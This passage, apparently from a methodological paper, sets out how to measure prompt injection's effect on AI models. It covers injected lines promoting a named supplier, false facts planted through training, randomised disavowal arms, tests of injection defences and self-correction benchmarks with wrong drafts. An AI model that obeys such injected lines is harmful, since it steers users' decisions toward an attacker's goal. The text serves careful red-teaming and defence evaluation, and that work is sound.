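| A penalty for the named supplier | 22% | 34% |
| Disruption, with choices closer to random | 33% | 33% |
| Caution, with more refusals to choose anyone | 27% | 27% |

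Half the difference between the two columns measures the directed influence. In the first row it is

(38 − 26) / 2 = 6 points

In the second row it is −6, which indicates overcorrection. In the last two rows it is zero because both injections have the same effect on X. The rates after injection are 3 points above or below the clean rate, which shows a general shift. To distinguish disruption from caution, the experimenter also has to record refusals and the choices of Y and Z.

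Injected content can disrupt a model's answers in general more than it pulls them toward the injected claim. Tian and Rizoiu measured the two effects separately in their guessing game about capital cities. In two small models, training on false facts moved 4.2 and 1.5 percentage points of the results from the true capital to the false one, after they subtracted the disagreement between clean models. It moved 8.9 and 10.0 points from the true capital to other cities. If they had counted only wrong answers, all of this would have looked like belief in the false facts.

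Opposite effects on different tasks can also cancel out in the average. In an example from Singh, the scores of two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Experimenters should therefore report how many individual choices changed in each direction, and how many change between two sets of clean runs.

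### When the model chooses whether to disavow

Comparing only the runs in which the assistant disavowed the line with the clean runs can bias the result, because those runs are not a random sample. The assistant may disavow the line more often when X is obviously a poor supplier, since the instruction then conflicts with everything else on the page.

Suppose half the tasks have an obviously poor X and the other half are close decisions:

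| Task | X chosen in clean runs | Exposed runs with a disavowal |
|---|---|---|
| X is obviously poor | 10% | 80% |
| Close decision | 50% | 20% |

The clean average is 30%. Of the runs with a disavowal, 80% involve an obviously poor X. If the line had no remaining influence at all, the assistant would choose X in

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

of those runs, which would look like an overcorrection of 12 points. If the line still raised X's chances by 12 points on every task, the rate would be 30%, and the experimenter would conclude that nothing remained.

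This is a general problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, advises against comparing groups by something that happened after the treatment and that the treatment may have affected. A drug that saves very weak patients can look harmful if researchers compare only the survivors, because the treated survivors include people who would have died without the drug. The problem is even more obvious here because the clean runs contain no line to disavow, so they have no matching subgroup.

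The safest remedy is to compare all exposed runs with all clean runs. This gives a fair estimate of how exposure changes the assistant's choices, although it combines runs where the assistant rejected the line with runs where it obeyed. If the assistant rejects the line nearly every time, combining them hardly matters.

Comparing runs of the same task removes the bias in the example above, since 10% would be compared with 10% and 50% with 50%. But some selection bias can remain within a task, because the assistant might disavow the line more often in runs where it already prefers Y.

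The experimenter can remove that selection too by assigning the disavowal at random. After the assistant has read X's page, the software inserts a disavowal into its reply in half of the exposed runs, and a neutral sentence of similar length in the other half, such as one noting that the page lists delivery terms. These are the disavowed and uncorrected arms. The assistant may disavow the line on its own in some of the uncorrected runs. The experimenter should keep those runs, since dropping them would bring the selection back, but they will lower the uncorrected rate and so make the residual share look larger.

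Inserting a disavowal tests the effect of the words themselves. That effect may differ from the effect of a disavowal the model writes after recognising the injection, and the model may also notice the insertion. Using disavowals that the same model wrote in other runs should reduce the second problem. Formatting also matters. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden tags to some messages, and that removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. It is therefore worth reporting both the randomised comparison and the comparison of all exposed runs without any inserted sentence.

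### What to record

These measures would also pick up effects beyond the attacker's exact goal:

| Measure | Supplier example |
|---|---|
| Inference questions | How reliable X's deliveries are likely to be in winter |
| Rankings | X's place among the three, even when it doesn't come first |
| Omissions | Whether the summary leaves out X's cancellation fee |
| Later turns | Which supplier the assistant suggests for a different order ten messages later |
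| Memory writes | What the assistant saves about X |
| Answer probabilities | The probability that the recommendation begins with "X" |

Measuring this many outcomes makes it likely that at least one will differ by chance, so the experimenter should name the main outcome in advance.

Testing later turns is worth the extra effort because different kinds of content fade differently. Wang injected content, added unrelated turns, and then checked whether the content still had an effect. Injected preferences and instructions, such as always recommending Python, still affected all ten runs after ten turns. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini consistently rejected the claim that Lyon was the capital of France, though some Qwen models did not. A test with only easy factual claims would have missed the longest-lasting effects.

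Searching the output for keywords can misclassify answers. In Wang's experiment, a search for "Lyon" counted the sentence "The capital is NOT Lyon, it's Paris" as contaminated. A person or a model should judge the meaning instead, without knowing which arm each answer came from. A disavowal would reveal the arm, so the experimenter should remove it before scoring the ranking and score the disavowal separately.

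Detection and resistance also need separate scores. The ranking measures resistance. To measure detection, the experimenter can copy the conversation after the ranking and ask the assistant in the copy whether anyone tried to influence it. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting later turns in the original.

Testers should also ask the detection question in the clean runs. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always disowned earlier assistant messages in transcripts of coding work, including most of the successful ones that it had written. A high detection rate would mean little for such a model. Detection rates also depend on the wording of the question, so a single rate applies only to the question used. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the inserted texts that opposed its preferences when asked the standard question, but 95% of those in its thinking with the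 most effective prompt.

### Testing a prompt-injection defence

A defence can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody attacks it, so it needs its own clean control. Suppose the assistant chooses X at these rates:

| | Clean pages | Pages with X's line |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 30% | 70% |
| With the defence | 24% | 32% |

The injected line still raises the defended assistant's rate of choosing X by 8 points, from 24% on clean pages to 32%. That is a fifth of the 40 points it adds without the defence. Comparing the 32% with the undefended assistant's clean rate of 30% would make the recovery seem almost complete, because the defence makes the assistant choose X less often in general, perhaps by filtering out some of X's real advantages.

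The injections should include near targets like those of Gong and colleagues as well as obvious hijacks. Their rule of excluding errors that also occur in a clean run helps, but when errors occur by chance, subtracting the error rate in clean runs from the rate in attacked runs works better. If a model makes a certain error in 10% of runs regardless of the injection, it will make the error in the attacked run but not in the clean one 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The exclusion rule would therefore give the injection a 9% success rate, while the difference between the two error rates would average zero.

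If the defence inserts a warning or a disavowal, the experimenter can randomise it as described above. If it deletes content, the excised arm shows whether the agent's notes still favour X. A report on the defence should include:

- the injected line, its mirrored version and the point at which the agent reads each;
- the number of different tasks and the number of runs per task;
- the rate at which the agent chooses the target in every arm, with and without the defence;
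- the gap from the defended agent's own clean runs, with its interval and the margin chosen in advance;
- detection, false alarms and resistance as separate figures;
- refusals, unfinished tasks, omissions and anything the agent saved to memory;
- results for all exposed runs, before any results for runs with a disavowal.

### Testing self-correction

The same design works for a benchmark in which a model sees a wrong solution and must produce a correct one. In the clean arm, the model sees only the question. In the uncorrected arm, it also sees a wrong draft, and in the corrected arm, it sees the same draft with a note that it is wrong. In the excised arm, the model criticises the draft, which is then removed while the criticism stays.

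In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran much of this experiment on 11 models. They asked each model to check a wrong draft and then write a new solution. In the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-OSS-20B solved 78.3% of the puzzles without a draft and 41.6% with a wrong one. The larger Nemotron-32B fell from 79.5% to 56.7%. In most of the tests, accuracy still dropped substantially when the models were told that the draft was wrong.

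The clean arm had nothing in place of the draft, so part of the drop could come from the longer prompt or from the request to check something. Adding one arm with a correct draft and another with unrelated text of the same length would separate these effects.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at runs in which the model had correctly said that the draft was wrong. In these runs, two Nemotron models roughly matched or exceeded their clean accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. They warn that this selection favours successful runs. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B still falls short is therefore fairly convincing, but Nemotron's recovery may partly reflect which runs were kept.

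The wrong drafts also influenced how the models solved the puzzles. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of calculations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. Much of this similarity could come from answers that repeated the draft's mistake, so a benchmark should also report similarity for correct answers alone. Another test would give the model one of two wrong drafts with different final answers. If the drafts influence the model, each wrong answer should be more common after the draft that contains it.

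The number of questions matters even when there are many answers. On one set of contest problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% with a wrong draft. Each figure comes from 208 answers, 16 to each of 13 questions. The drop amounts to 12 answers, so a single question could account for all of it.

A report on self-correction should include:

- accuracy without a draft, with an unmarked wrong draft, with a draft marked as wrong, and after deletion of the draft;
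- accuracy with a correct draft and with unrelated text of the same length;
- the share of wrong answers that match the draft's answer, compared with the share in clean runs;
- errors from the draft that remain in the working behind correct answers;
- how often the model rejects wrong drafts, and how often it rejects correct ones;
- the number of questions as well as the number of answers, with intervals calculated by question;
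- results for all runs, before any results for runs in which the model noticed the error.
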